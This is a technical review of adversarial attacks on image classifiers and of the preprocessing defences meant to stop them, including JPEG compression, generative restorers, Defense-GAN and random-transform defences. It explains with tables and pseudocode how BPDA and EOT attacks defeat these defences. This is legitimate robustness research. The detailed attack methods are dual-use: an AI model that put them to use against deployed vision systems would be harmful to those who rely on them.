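JPEG compression at quality 50 preserves nearly half of the clean accuracy if the attacker is unaware of it, but almost none if the attacker computes gradients through JPEG at the same quality setting. However, adversarial images built for quality 50 are no more effective at quality 25 than those built without accounting for JPEG.

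Shin and Song solved this by combining the gradients from four copies of the system, one without JPEG and one for each JPEG quality setting, giving more weight to the copies whose loss was still low. The resulting images worked at every setting. In a targeted attack with a budget of 7 levels, the success rate at quality 25 rose from 0.1% to 69.1%. The paper's headline claim of a 691-fold improvement comes from this result.

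Later work refined the approximation. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) compared the cubic formula with a Fourier series on 1,000 ImageNet images and found the cubic closer to real rounding at every quality factor. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) matched a real encoder's output more closely than the best earlier version, by 3.47 decibels on average and 9.51 at strong compression, which reduced the squared error to about a half and a ninth of its earlier level.

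Compression still hampers attackers who do not plan for it. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos say in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* that compression severely limits where attacks can be used, because nearly every web application compresses images. Their method searches for the compression quality that best suits each image.

### Nine defences from one conference

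Athalye and colleagues tried BPDA and related attacks on the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, each within the budget its paper had set.

| Defence | Images | Attack | Accuracy left |
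|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | BPDA | 55% |
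| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | PGD or Carlini-Wagner | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | PGD or Carlini-Wagner | 15% |

Only the defences in the last two rows did not hide their gradients. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a weaker case than the others because its inventors proposed it for analysing adversarial examples, not as a defence.

The attack on thermometer encoding uses a stand-in other than the identity. The encoding compares a brightness value with a series of thresholds and writes a 1 for each threshold the value exceeds, so each entry is a step function of brightness. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp that starts at the threshold and rises with brightness.

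The inventors' own attack left the encoded classifier with 50% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, whereas BPDA reduced it to 0%. The inventors reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding. This is probably because they had trained the network against their own weak attack, which did not make it robust to a stronger one.

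Athalye and colleagues chose their attack on each of Guo and colleagues' five transformations according to whether it was random, non-differentiable or both. JPEG and bit-depth reduction are fixed functions that involve rounding, so it was enough to replace them with the identity function on the backward pass. Random cropping is differentiable once a crop is chosen, so it was enough to average the gradient over many crops. Total variance minimisation and image quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined the two methods. Against the strongest defence, the targeted attack succeeded on every image.

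The size of the perturbation in this experiment is less certain than the result. The root-mean-square budget of 0.05 mentioned earlier is about 13 brightness levels per value, but the same paper's summary table gives 0.005. If 0.05 is correct, the attack could change the image considerably more than the common budget of 8/255 allows.

### The reply from Feature Distillation

Liu and colleagues answered that compression can still help if its rounding steps are large enough. They ran the released BPDA code for 100 iterations against an Inception v3 classifier. They compared JPEG with their own flatter quantization table at its original step sizes and at two and three times those sizes.

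| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 77% | 0% |
| Image quilting | 72% | 0% |
| Total variance minimisation | 68% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
| Feature Distillation, steps of 20 and 30 | 77% | 10% |
| Feature Distillation, steps of 40 and 60 | 76% | 42% |
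| Feature Distillation, steps of 60 and 90 | 74% | 60% |

JPEG at quality 10 raises accuracy under attack from 0 to 45% but lowers clean accuracy by 17 points. Liu and colleagues explain that removing a perturbation from the lowest frequency requires a large step there, and that scaling up the whole standard table to get one makes the steps for fine patterns very large. At quality 10, the first entry is 80, and many entries for fine patterns reach the maximum of 255. The largest step in Liu and colleagues' own table is 90, which probably explains how it keeps 74% clean accuracy.

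The gain looks real, but its size is doubtful. Liu and colleagues attacked 100 images, so the 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. They describe choosing images that the classifier already got right, whereas the clean accuracy covers all images. If they did so here, 60% corresponds to about 47% on a random sample. Their attack also used few steps, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, as many as the attack needed to converge.

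A more basic problem is that the identity becomes a worse stand-in as the rounding steps grow, so larger rounding steps weaken this attack even where they do not remove adversarial examples. Shin and Song's results suggest that this matters. Their attack through differentiable JPEG at quality 25 reduced accuracy from 60.2% to 12.9% in ten iterations, with changes limited to one brightness level. Liu and colleagues used the identity and still measured 34% accuracy at quality 20 after 100 iterations. The comparison is loose because the classifiers differ and Athalye and colleagues designed their ImageNet attacks to reach a chosen class, which is harder than causing any error. Still, it would be surprising if accuracy stayed at 34% under an attack through differentiable JPEG, which Liu and colleagues did not try for their table.

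Evaluations of defences are often weak because they reuse existing attack code. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) obtained a similar partial result for Feature Distillation in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*. They rebuilt six defences and ran BPDA against each for 50 rounds. Feature Distillation kept about 40% accuracy. The other five, which included plain JPEG and SHIELD, kept less than 5%, and the targeted attack succeeded on more than 90% of images. SHIELD's random blocks therefore did little to stop an attacker who planned for compression,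 at least without the retrained networks that Das and colleagues had used alongside them.

Compression still has some value in newer settings. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked robot-control models in simulation by pasting a small patch into the wrist-camera image. JPEG at quality 50 cut the attack's success from nearly 100% to 2%, and success recovered only to 28.7% when they put JPEG inside the PGD loop. *MetaCloak-JPEG* also optimises perturbations through JPEG, in its case to protect photographs from deepfake software, but Fardin and colleagues tested it on only four images. They claim to be the first to optimise perturbations through differentiable JPEG, but Shin and Song had already done this.

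### Moving the cleaned image far from the original

Qiu and colleagues concluded from BPDA's success that if the attack depends on g(x) ≈ x, a defence should make g(x) very different from x without changing the classifier's answer. They also wanted g to be random and non-differentiable.

They met these conditions by combining the rounding from Feature Distillation with a new transformation, Random Distortion over Grids. This transformation divides the image into cells, stretches or squeezes each by a random amount, and reassembles the picture, so that most pixels move and some disappear. After both operations, an image has a structural similarity of only 0.31 to the original, on a scale where identical images score 1. The clean test images were all ones the classifier labelled correctly without the defence, and it still labelled 95% of them correctly with the defence.

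The distortion defeats the identity approximation because it shifts the image by a few pixels. The gradient at a given position in the distorted image then belongs to a different pixel of the original, so the attacker changes the wrong pixels. BPDA combined with averaging over random draws left the classifier with 58% accuracy and reached the attacker's chosen class on only 7% of images.

But this argument works only against one stand-in for g. The general method uses a function that resembles g, but the attacker doesn't need to approximate a geometric distortion. Once the attacker has drawn a set of random shifts, each output pixel is a copy or a weighted average of known input pixels, so backpropagation can return the gradient to exactly those pixels.

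Qiu and colleagues' own results support this. Random resizing and padding, used alone, kept accuracy near 70% when the attacker replaced it with the identity. When the attacker also averaged gradients over random draws, accuracy fell below 20% within 20 rounds, and the targeted attack soon succeeded on every image. *FenceBox* (2020) reports the same pattern for the grid distortion alone. The distortion withstood BPDA even at the largest budget tested, but accuracy fell below 20% once the attacker averaged gradients over random draws.

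The combined defence also failed against an attack that Qiu and colleagues call semi-brute-force. They computed averaged gradients through the distortion but not the compression, and checked after each round whether the image also fooled the full system. The attack had succeeded on 40% of images after 50 rounds and on 90% after 10,000, which took just under 20 hours and reduced accuracy to 8%. Making the compression three times as strong kept the success rate below 50% for all 10,000 rounds.

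Qiu and colleagues consider the attack too computationally demanding to be practical. Athalye and colleagues reject computation time as a defence in general, arguing that slowing an attack does not make a classifier more robust. The attack takes twenty hours on a machine with four consumer graphics cards, which is a modest amount of computation for a determined attacker.

Neither attack on the combined defence used everything the attacker knew. One appears to have treated the distortion as the identity, although its exact gradient was available, and the other left the compression out of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to include every preprocessing step they can, or a close approximation of it. For this defence, such an attack would use the exact gradient of the distortion, use the identity or a differentiable JPEG only for the rounding, and average over random draws.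 Qiu and colleagues report no such attack, so the 58% is best read as the accuracy under an attack that approximated the defence's gradient poorly.

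## Restoring the compressed image with a generative model

Ferrari and colleagues argue that a JPEG defence needs a very low quality factor to resist BPDA and EOT, and that such strong compression harms classification by itself. They therefore repair the image after compressing it. Classifiers train mostly on photographs with little visible damage, so a blocky, blurred picture differs from their training data. A restorer makes the picture resemble that data again, which lets the defender compress harder for the same loss of clean accuracy.

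The restorer cannot recover what compression has discarded, so it fills in the missing detail from patterns it learned in other photographs. If rounding erases a perturbation completely, the restorer receives the same image as it would have without the attack and produces the same output. But if the attacker pushes a coefficient over a rounding boundary, only the rest of the image can indicate that the decoded value is wrong.

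### The manifold argument

An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each brightness value. Almost every point in that space looks like static, and photographs of real things fill only a thin region, which researchers call the natural image manifold. According to the manifold hypothesis, a classifier learns to label images in this region, and an attack works by pushing an image out of it. A restorer that moves the image back should recover the correct label. Ferrari and colleagues describe their defence as two mappings. JPEG maps an attacked image into the set of compressed images, and the restorer maps it from there to the set of natural images.

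Some evidence supports the first half of the hypothesis. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each brightness value from the values before it, on clean CIFAR-10 images. The model gave attacked images much lower probabilities than clean ones, although its training used neither the attacks nor the classifier. But it also gave low probabilities to images with random noise of up to 8 brightness levels. That noise lowered a ResNet's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, while an iterated FGSM attack with the same limit lowered it to 0%. An image can therefore leave the manifold without fooling the classifier, because the direction of the change also matters.

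Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether restoration returns attacked images to the manifold of natural images. They trained a network to distinguish clean images from attacked ones, with 99.6% accuracy, and then ran it on attacked images they had restored. It labelled about 91% of them clean. This is good evidence that restoration removes the traces of those particular attacks, but weaker evidence that it returns images to the manifold, because the network had learned only how clean images differ from a handful of known attacks.

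The second half of the hypothesis is more doubtful, because even returning an image perfectly to the manifold helps only if the classifier correctly labels natural-looking images near the original. Later attacks on generative defences showed that classifiers often mislabel such images.

### How AR-GAN repairs a JPEG image

Ferrari and colleagues restore the compressed image with AR-GAN (artefact removal by a generative adversarial network). Galteri, Seidenari and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Deep Generative Adversarial Compression Artifact Removal* to make compressed pictures look better. It has two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator takes a decoded JPEG image and outputs a restored one, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is an original or a restoration. The process alternates between training the discriminator to tell the two apart and training the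 generator to produce images that the discriminator classes as originals.

The discriminator helps prevent blur. Many different originals compress to the same JPEG image, and a generator trained only to minimise squared error does best by outputting their average. Averaging smooths out fine texture, since each original has it in a slightly different place. A discriminator easily distinguishes such smooth images from originals, so the generator has to produce one plausible texture. Galteri and colleagues found that their GAN produced more photorealistic detail than networks trained on squared error or structural similarity. It also improved object detection more when used to preprocess images so heavily compressed that detectors otherwise failed.

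The generator is a chain of convolutional layers and residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of computing a new output from scratch. The whole network works in the same way:

restored image = JPEG image + predicted correction

The generator therefore only has to learn what compression changed. Ferrari and colleagues found that this made training faster and more stable. They trained the generator on randomly flipped and rotated patches of 256 by 256 pixels from DIV2K, a collection of high-resolution photographs. Each training step used 16 patches, and training ran for 20 passes through the data.

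AR-GAN uses a separately trained network for each JPEG quality factor, because the artefacts change with the setting. A network trained to repair the heavy blocking of quality 20 would probably overcorrect an image at quality 60. None of the networks was trained on adversarial images. Each network is differentiable, so an attacker who has its weights can backpropagate through it exactly and needs a differentiable approximation only for JPEG's rounding.

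### Other ways to discard and rebuild

Several other defences also discard part of the image and rebuild it with a trained network.

| Design | What the first step removes | What the restorer outputs | Restorer's training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG with AR-GAN | Detail lost in rounding DCT coefficients | JPEG image plus a correction | Clean photographs |
| Learned compression | 12 of the 24 bits per pixel | Image rebuilt from the code | Clean CIFAR-10 images |
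| Super-resolution | Small wavelet coefficients | Image with twice the width and height | Clean photographs |
| Reduced pixel depth | Most brightness levels | Image with all levels | Clean and attacked images |
| Cleaning with feedback | Small DCT coefficients | Several estimates merged into one | Attacked images |

Jia, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *ComDefend*, replaced JPEG with a compressor that learns what to keep. One nine-layer network turns each 24-bit pixel into a 12-bit code, and another rebuilds the image from the codes. They trained the two together to minimise

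(1/2N) Σ ‖Rec(Com(x) + φ) − x‖² + λ ‖Com(x)‖²

where Com is the compressor, Rec the restorer, N the number of images and φ random Gaussian noise. The second term pushes the code towards zeros. The noise has a less obvious purpose. During training, each entry of the code can take any value between 0 and 1, so the compressor could store detail in fine shades that disappear when the defence rounds the entries to bits. The noise makes those shades unreliable, and the compressor learns to use values close to 0 and 1 instead.

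Jia and colleagues chose 12 bits because this gave the most accurate reconstructions, with an error equivalent to about 6.6 brightness levels per value. The comparison looks noisy, because 14 bits did worse than 8 even though a compressor could ignore the extra bits. Jia and colleagues report that ComDefend outperformed earlier defences on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including the denoiser that won a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. Ferrari and colleagues describe ComDefend as extremely robust when its training includes adversarial images, but somewhat less robust when it does not. Zhang et al. (2021), in *Adversarial example defense based on image reconstruction*, say that it performs poorly against iterated FGSM.

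Mustafa and colleagues start with wavelet denoising, which shrinks small coefficients in a wavelet transform of the image. A super-resolution network called EDSR then doubles the image's width and height, adding fine detail learned from DIV2K. They attacked the undefended classifier, then applied each defence to the resulting images. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 on 5,000 ImageNet images that it classified correctly before the attack. The attack budget is 10 levels for FGSM and 16 for the two attacks with random resizing.

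| Defence | No attack | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | Iterative FGSM with random resizing | The same with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30.5% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| JPEG | 96.0% | 48.8% | 80.5% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Random resizing and padding | 97.3% | 53.2% | 89.5% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Denoising and super-resolution | 97.0% | 79.7% | 96.0% | 67.9% | 31.7% |

Super-resolution does best in every column with an attack, and it loses only 3 points on clean images. The last two attacks, which are the most informative, resize and pad the image at random while building the perturbation, which makes it more likely to survive later processing. The stronger of them reduced accuracy to 31.7% even without information about the restorer. Simple interpolation, which is not trained on natural images, also gave some protection against the weaker attacks, so part of the benefit probably comes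 from resizing and has little to do with the manifold.

The denoising step in Mustafa and colleagues' pipeline subtracts a threshold from large coefficients and sets small ones to zero. Its slope is 1 for every coefficient it doesn't set to zero, so an attacker can follow its gradient far more easily than one through JPEG's rounding, even though Mustafa and colleagues call the pipeline non-differentiable because of this step. For super-resolution, they used EDSR as trained on ordinary photographs, and added adversarial images only in a separate experiment that retrained a classifier. Ferrari and colleagues appear to have misread this, because they write that the super-resolution network learned from adversarial images and therefore consider the method hard to compare with theirs.

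The defence by Zhang et al. reduces the number of brightness levels in each channel and repairs the result with a network modelled on EDSR. Strong reduction broke up the perturbation but lost so much information that the classifier often chose a class that was neither the true one nor the attacker's. Training the network partly on adversarial images helped with this but made repairs to ordinary images slightly worse.

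In *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, Yuan and He (2020) clean the image repeatedly. Their first layer applies the DCT and sets small coefficients to zero. A generative network then estimates the clean image and uses that estimate, together with the first layer's output, to produce a new one. This loop usually runs two to four times, and another network merges the estimates. Yuan and He justify the first layer by treating the perturbation as white noise, but an attacker can concentrate the change in a few large coefficients, which this layer leaves unchanged.

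They trained the system on PGD images and report 91.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 88.6% under white-box PGD at a budget of about 8 levels, and 85.8% under BPDA. These figures are far above the 47% that adversarial training achieved, but other results in the same paper cast doubt on them. Black-box PGD reduced accuracy further than the white-box attack did, to 82.8%, although a white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows. PGD was also no more effective than FGSM, which takes a single step. Both results suggest that the white-box attack, which took only ten steps, used poor gradients.

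### Projecting an image onto a generative model

The restorers described so far compute their output in one or a few passes, without requiring it to look natural. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN apply the manifold argument more directly. They search for an image close to the input that either has high probability under a generative model (PixelDefend) or can be produced by one (Defense-GAN).

PixelDefend looks for the most probable image under PixelCNN within 16 brightness levels of the input. An exact search is not feasible, so PixelDefend goes through the pixel values in order and sets each to the most probable one in the permitted range. Song and colleagues reported that this lowered a ResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 85%, and raised its accuracy under the strongest of their attacks from 0% to 46% when each pixel value could change by up to 8 levels. Those attacks targeted the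 classifier alone. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system by backpropagating through every step of the search, but the gradients vanished and the resulting images were identical to the originals. Generating 100 of them took about ten hours.

Athalye and colleagues avoided that calculation with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%. The attack suits PixelDefend because the defence may change each value by at most 16 levels, so g(x) ≈ x by design. Song and colleagues had reported large gains from combining PixelDefend with adversarial training, but Athalye and colleagues found the combination no more robust than adversarial training alone.

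Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) introduced in *Defense-GAN*, makes larger changes. It uses a GAN whose generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. For an input x, the defence searches for

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z*) to the classifier instead of x. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting points and keeps the best result. With an ideal GAN, Samangouei and colleagues show, clean images would come back almost unchanged. That the search also removes adversarial noise is, in their words, something they "hypothesize". Their own tests show a limit to this: under a black-box FGSM attack, accuracy fell again once the search ran for too many steps, because the generator began to reproduce some of the noise.

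White-box attacks hardly affected the defence in the original tests. One handwritten-digit classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under FGSM and 98.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Athalye and colleagues found these figures suspicious because the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled even the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time, although it had no limit on the size of its changes and could in principle have replaced one digit with another. They concluded that backpropagating through hundreds of search steps had ruined the gradient.

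### Adversarial examples the generator can produce

Athalye and colleagues then tested the manifold argument. They searched over latent codes, rather than pixels, for an image G(z) that was close to the original digit but misclassified. They succeeded every time, and the average change was only 1.46 times as large as the change needed to fool the undefended classifier.

The main objection to the manifold argument is that the classifier also makes mistakes on images that the generator can produce, not only on images far from anything natural, because its class boundaries run through both. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, found the same with faces. They searched for pairs of nearly identical generated faces that a gender classifier labelled differently. The classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of the pairs that met their distance limit.

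A perfect projector would not protect against adversarial images that the generator G can produce. It maps every image to the nearest one G can produce, so it leaves G(z) unchanged. The attacker could ignore the projector's search and backpropagate once through G, which is an ordinary network.

Yet these images failed against the real Defense-GAN. Its search starts from random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it usually ends at a code near z rather than at z itself. The attack minimised the change to each image, which left the image only just on the wrong side of a class boundary, and a small, unpredictable shift is often enough to return it to the right side. The search's imprecision therefore acted as random noise that made the defence harder to attack. Jalal and colleagues saw the same effect with their pairs of face images. Both images in each pair received the same label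 once they had passed through the actual search.

Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA against the real search and succeeded on 45% of the digits, leaving 55% accuracy. The identity function is a worse approximation here than for PixelDefend, because G(z*) is not constrained to lie within a fixed distance of x.

In a 2019 revision of their paper, Jalal and colleagues broke the defence almost completely. They also searched over latent codes, but added random noise to G(z) and averaged the loss over 100 draws, a form of EOT. This steered the search towards images that the classifier would still get wrong after a small change in any direction. Using the same budget and defence settings as Athalye and colleagues, they reduced accuracy to 3%. They also tried several noise levels against the settings Samangouei and colleagues recommended, which make the defence's search shorter and its results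 more variable, and reduced accuracy to 5%.

The budget was large, equal to a typical change of about 36 brightness levels per pixel, but Samangouei and colleagues had claimed robustness to FGSM changes of 76 levels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore describes Defense-GAN as broken. In 2022, Ferrari and colleagues still listed it among the few methods that partly resist BPDA, which is correct for BPDA alone but omits the stronger attack.

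### Training the restorer on attacks against the whole system

A restorer can also make a classifier easier to attack. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) placed three existing restorers, each trained on oblivious attacks, in front of an adversarially trained classifier. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 that used the gradients of both the restorer and the classifier.

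| Restorer | No attack | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 43.3% |
| APE-GAN | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| NRP | 82.4% | 13.7% |
| HGD | 82.6% | 7.9% |
| Jointly trained restorer | 83.7% | 41.7% |

All three existing restorers reduced robust accuracy, and HGD, the competition winner that ComDefend had outperformed, removed most of it. A restorer is itself a neural network, and it can turn a small change in its input into a large change in its output. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the restored images were on average 2.5 times as far from the originals as the attacked images were.

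Their remedy is to train the restorer on attacks against the restorer and classifier together. For each batch of images, they search for the perturbation that most disturbs the classifier's internal features after restoration, then adjust only the restorer so that the restored image stays close to the clean one and receives the correct label. This recovers nearly all the lost robustness, and the same restorer works with classifiers it did not see in training. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of several strong attacks, a second classifier had 44.1% accuracy with no restorer, 43.3% with the new one, and 18.5% with the best of the three older ones.

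Joint training therefore made the restorer roughly harmless but added no protection beyond what the classifier already had. It also removes one advantage of restoration, because the defender must again generate attacks during training. AR-GAN has had no such training, and the classifiers it is meant to protect have little robustness of their own. Against an attacker who has the weights of every network, AR-GAN's protection has to come mainly from the compression and from settings the attacker cannot predict.

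## Random parameters and attacks that average over them

An attacker who has the code and weights of a fixed cleaning step can run it and see exactly what the classifier will receive. Random settings prevent the attacker from knowing this in advance, because the attacker has to choose a perturbation before the defence draws its settings. For example, (Compress and Restore)^N draws new JPEG qualities for each input and uses the restorers that match them.

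Random parameters hamper PGD because each gradient is computed for one particular draw. Suppose a defence shifts every image sideways by a random number of pixels. If PGD uses the gradient for a shift of two pixels to the left, its changes land on features the classifier uses after that shift. If the next draw shifts the image three pixels to the right, the same changes land elsewhere. An attack that takes many steps against one draw can therefore fit that draw closely and fail on the next.

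*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence based on this idea. It resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels and places the result at a random position on a black 331 by 331 canvas. An image of width r fits in (332 − r)² positions, which gives 12,528 patterns over the 32 widths. With the defence, Inception v3 still correctly classified 97.3% of the images it had classified correctly without it. An adversarially trained network with this defence in front came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, scoring 0.924, against 0.773 for the network alone.

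An attacker who knew about the defence but prepared for only one fixed pattern gained little. FGSM with a budget of 2 levels left Inception v3 with 63.8% accuracy, compared with 65.1% when the attack ignored the defence. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack prepared for several fixed patterns together and left 32.8%. They called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible".

### The gradient of an average

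Expectation over Transformation (EOT) does not need to visit every pattern. Write θ for the random settings and t(x; θ) for the transformed image. The attacker looks for a perturbation that raises the loss on average over the draws:

J(x) = E_θ[L(f(t(x; θ)), y)]

With a finite number of settings, this expectation is a sum of losses, each weighted by the probability p(θ) of its setting. The probabilities do not depend on the image, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

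∇ₓJ(x) = Σ p(θ) ∇ₓL(f(t(x; θ)), y) = E_θ[∇ₓL(f(t(x; θ)), y)]

The gradient of the average loss is therefore the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it by sampling. At each PGD step, the attack draws m fresh settings and computes

ĝ = (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(f(t(x; θⱼ)), y), for j = 1 to m

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to make physical objects that a classifier mislabels from many viewpoints. The random transformation there was the change of viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues then used EOT against random defences.

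The estimate is correct on average but noisy. If one entry of the gradient has variance σ² across draws, the mean of m independent draws has variance σ²/m and a typical error of σ/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so noise matters only when it flips the sign. The table shows an entry with a true value of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 across draws, assuming normally distributed noise.

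| Draws per step | Typical error | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 63% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 85% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.30 | more than 99.9% |

Even a single draw is right more often than wrong, and an attack with many steps gets many chances to correct its mistakes.

### Combining EOT with BPDA

Averaging alone does nothing against JPEG at a random quality. Every draw has a gradient of zero, so the average is zero too. For defences that are both random and non-differentiable, the attacker uses a stand-in inside each draw:

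```
d = 0
repeat m times:
    θ = fresh random settings
    z = t(x'; θ)                       # real defence, forwards
    v = gradient of L(f(z), y) with respect to z
    d = d + (Jacobian of h at x', same θ)ᵀ · v / m
x' = Π(x' + α · sign(d))
```

The stand-in h should use the same settings as the forward pass. Using the identity as h would send the gradient to the wrong pixels whenever a random draw moves the image, as with Qiu and colleagues' grid distortion.

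The combined estimate has a random error and an error from the stand-in. Taking more draws reduces only the random error, so an attacker can average over thousands of draws and still follow a bad direction, as the history of a later defence shows.

Attacking Xie and colleagues' defence requires no stand-in, because resizing and padding are differentiable once the attacker knows the pattern. Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its few fixed patterns, so they used new random patterns at every step. They counted an attack as successful only if the defended classifier misclassified the image in all ten trials. Even so, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0% with perturbations of at most 8/255, and the classifier assigned every image to the attacker's chosen class. The attack used 30 random patterns at each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradient computations per image. This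 is more than twice the number of patterns that Xie and colleagues had considered too many to attack.

### A barrage of transformations

One response was to add much more randomness. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines many individually weak transformations into a defence called BaRT. Its pool of 25 includes JPEG compression, blurring, added noise, colour changes, cropping and a swirl that twists part of the picture. For each input, BaRT picks several, gives each a random strength and applies them in random order.

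Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work. *Demystify Random Transform Defenses* (Sitawarin, 2022) gives the underlying rise as 1.5% to 36%. Raff and colleagues' evaluation was serious for its time because it used PGD with both EOT and BPDA. For BPDA, they trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation.

Those trained stand-ins were the weak point. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT, whose original code and weights were not public, and attacked it with several kinds of gradient. They tested 1,000 images from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, and limited perturbations to 16/255. The defence applied ten transformations to each input.

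| Gradient used in the attack | Full BaRT | BaRT with differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained stand-ins for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for all | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact for all | – | 26.1% |

The trained stand-ins did worse than the identity, partly because of their architecture. Each had six convolutional layers with small filters, so an output pixel could depend only on input pixels within 11 positions of it. Cropping and then resizing a 224-pixel-wide image can move a pixel much further than 11 positions.

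The networks were also trained on untransformed images, but in the attack most of them received images that several other transformations had already altered. The attack used the chain rule to multiply ten Jacobians together, so one bad approximation could spoil the whole gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues add that training may have found poor solutions. Each network had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, but on a 0-to-1 scale, a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 25 brightness levels, which is more than the attacker's whole perturbation budget.

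The two versions of BaRT have almost equal accuracy, 25% and 26%, under the best attack on each. The non-differentiable transformations therefore seem to have done little except make the defence harder to evaluate. For this reason, Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that random defences use only differentiable transformations. Their attacks on BaRT ran for only 40 steps, and their later experiments showed that this is far too few against this kind of defence, so even 25% is probably too high.

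### Why noisy gradients mattered

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type that they could. They started with 33 differentiable transformations and used an automatic search to tune each one's strength, or how often it was applied, to improve robust accuracy. The defence averages the classifier's probabilities over 20 transformed copies of the image.

| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
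|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, an evaluation that ended with standard EOT would have made the defence look very successful. AutoAttack was even less effective, partly because it usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which may happen only because the defence's random parameters favoured the attack on that run.

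The standard attack's gradients were correct on average but too noisy. For stochastic gradient methods on well-behaved problems, the error after T steps shrinks roughly as 1/T + σ/√T, so the noise term, σ/√T, dominates in long attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient's signs, which would be 1 if each sign were a coin toss between +1 and −1. The standard attack had a variance of 0.97, which implies that a single draw agreed with the majority sign for only about 59% of the entries.

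Much of this noise came from the order of the transformations, which changed with every draw. Using the same order for all draws within a step biases the gradient but lowers the variance to 0.94, or about 62% agreement. This change alone reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 51.4%.

With 200 steps, the standard attack left accuracy at about 75% whether it used 5, 10 or 20 draws per step. This is probably because it computes the cross-entropy loss separately for each draw. The gradient of this loss nearly vanishes when the classifier is confident and correct, so the draws that already fool the classifier dominate the averaged gradient. The new attack averages the classifier's raw class scores over the draws, then maximises the gap between the highest wrong score and the true class's score. With this loss, increasing the draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy from 71% to 62%.

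Two further changes accounted for most of the remaining drop in accuracy. The new attack gives less weight to gradients that pass through the network's residual blocks, because these vary more between draws. It also uses momentum, a running sum of past gradients, so that each step uses information from the draws of many earlier steps. The momentum method alone reduced accuracy to 23%, the new loss and reweighting without momentum reduced it to 51%, and all of them together reduced it to 6.3%.

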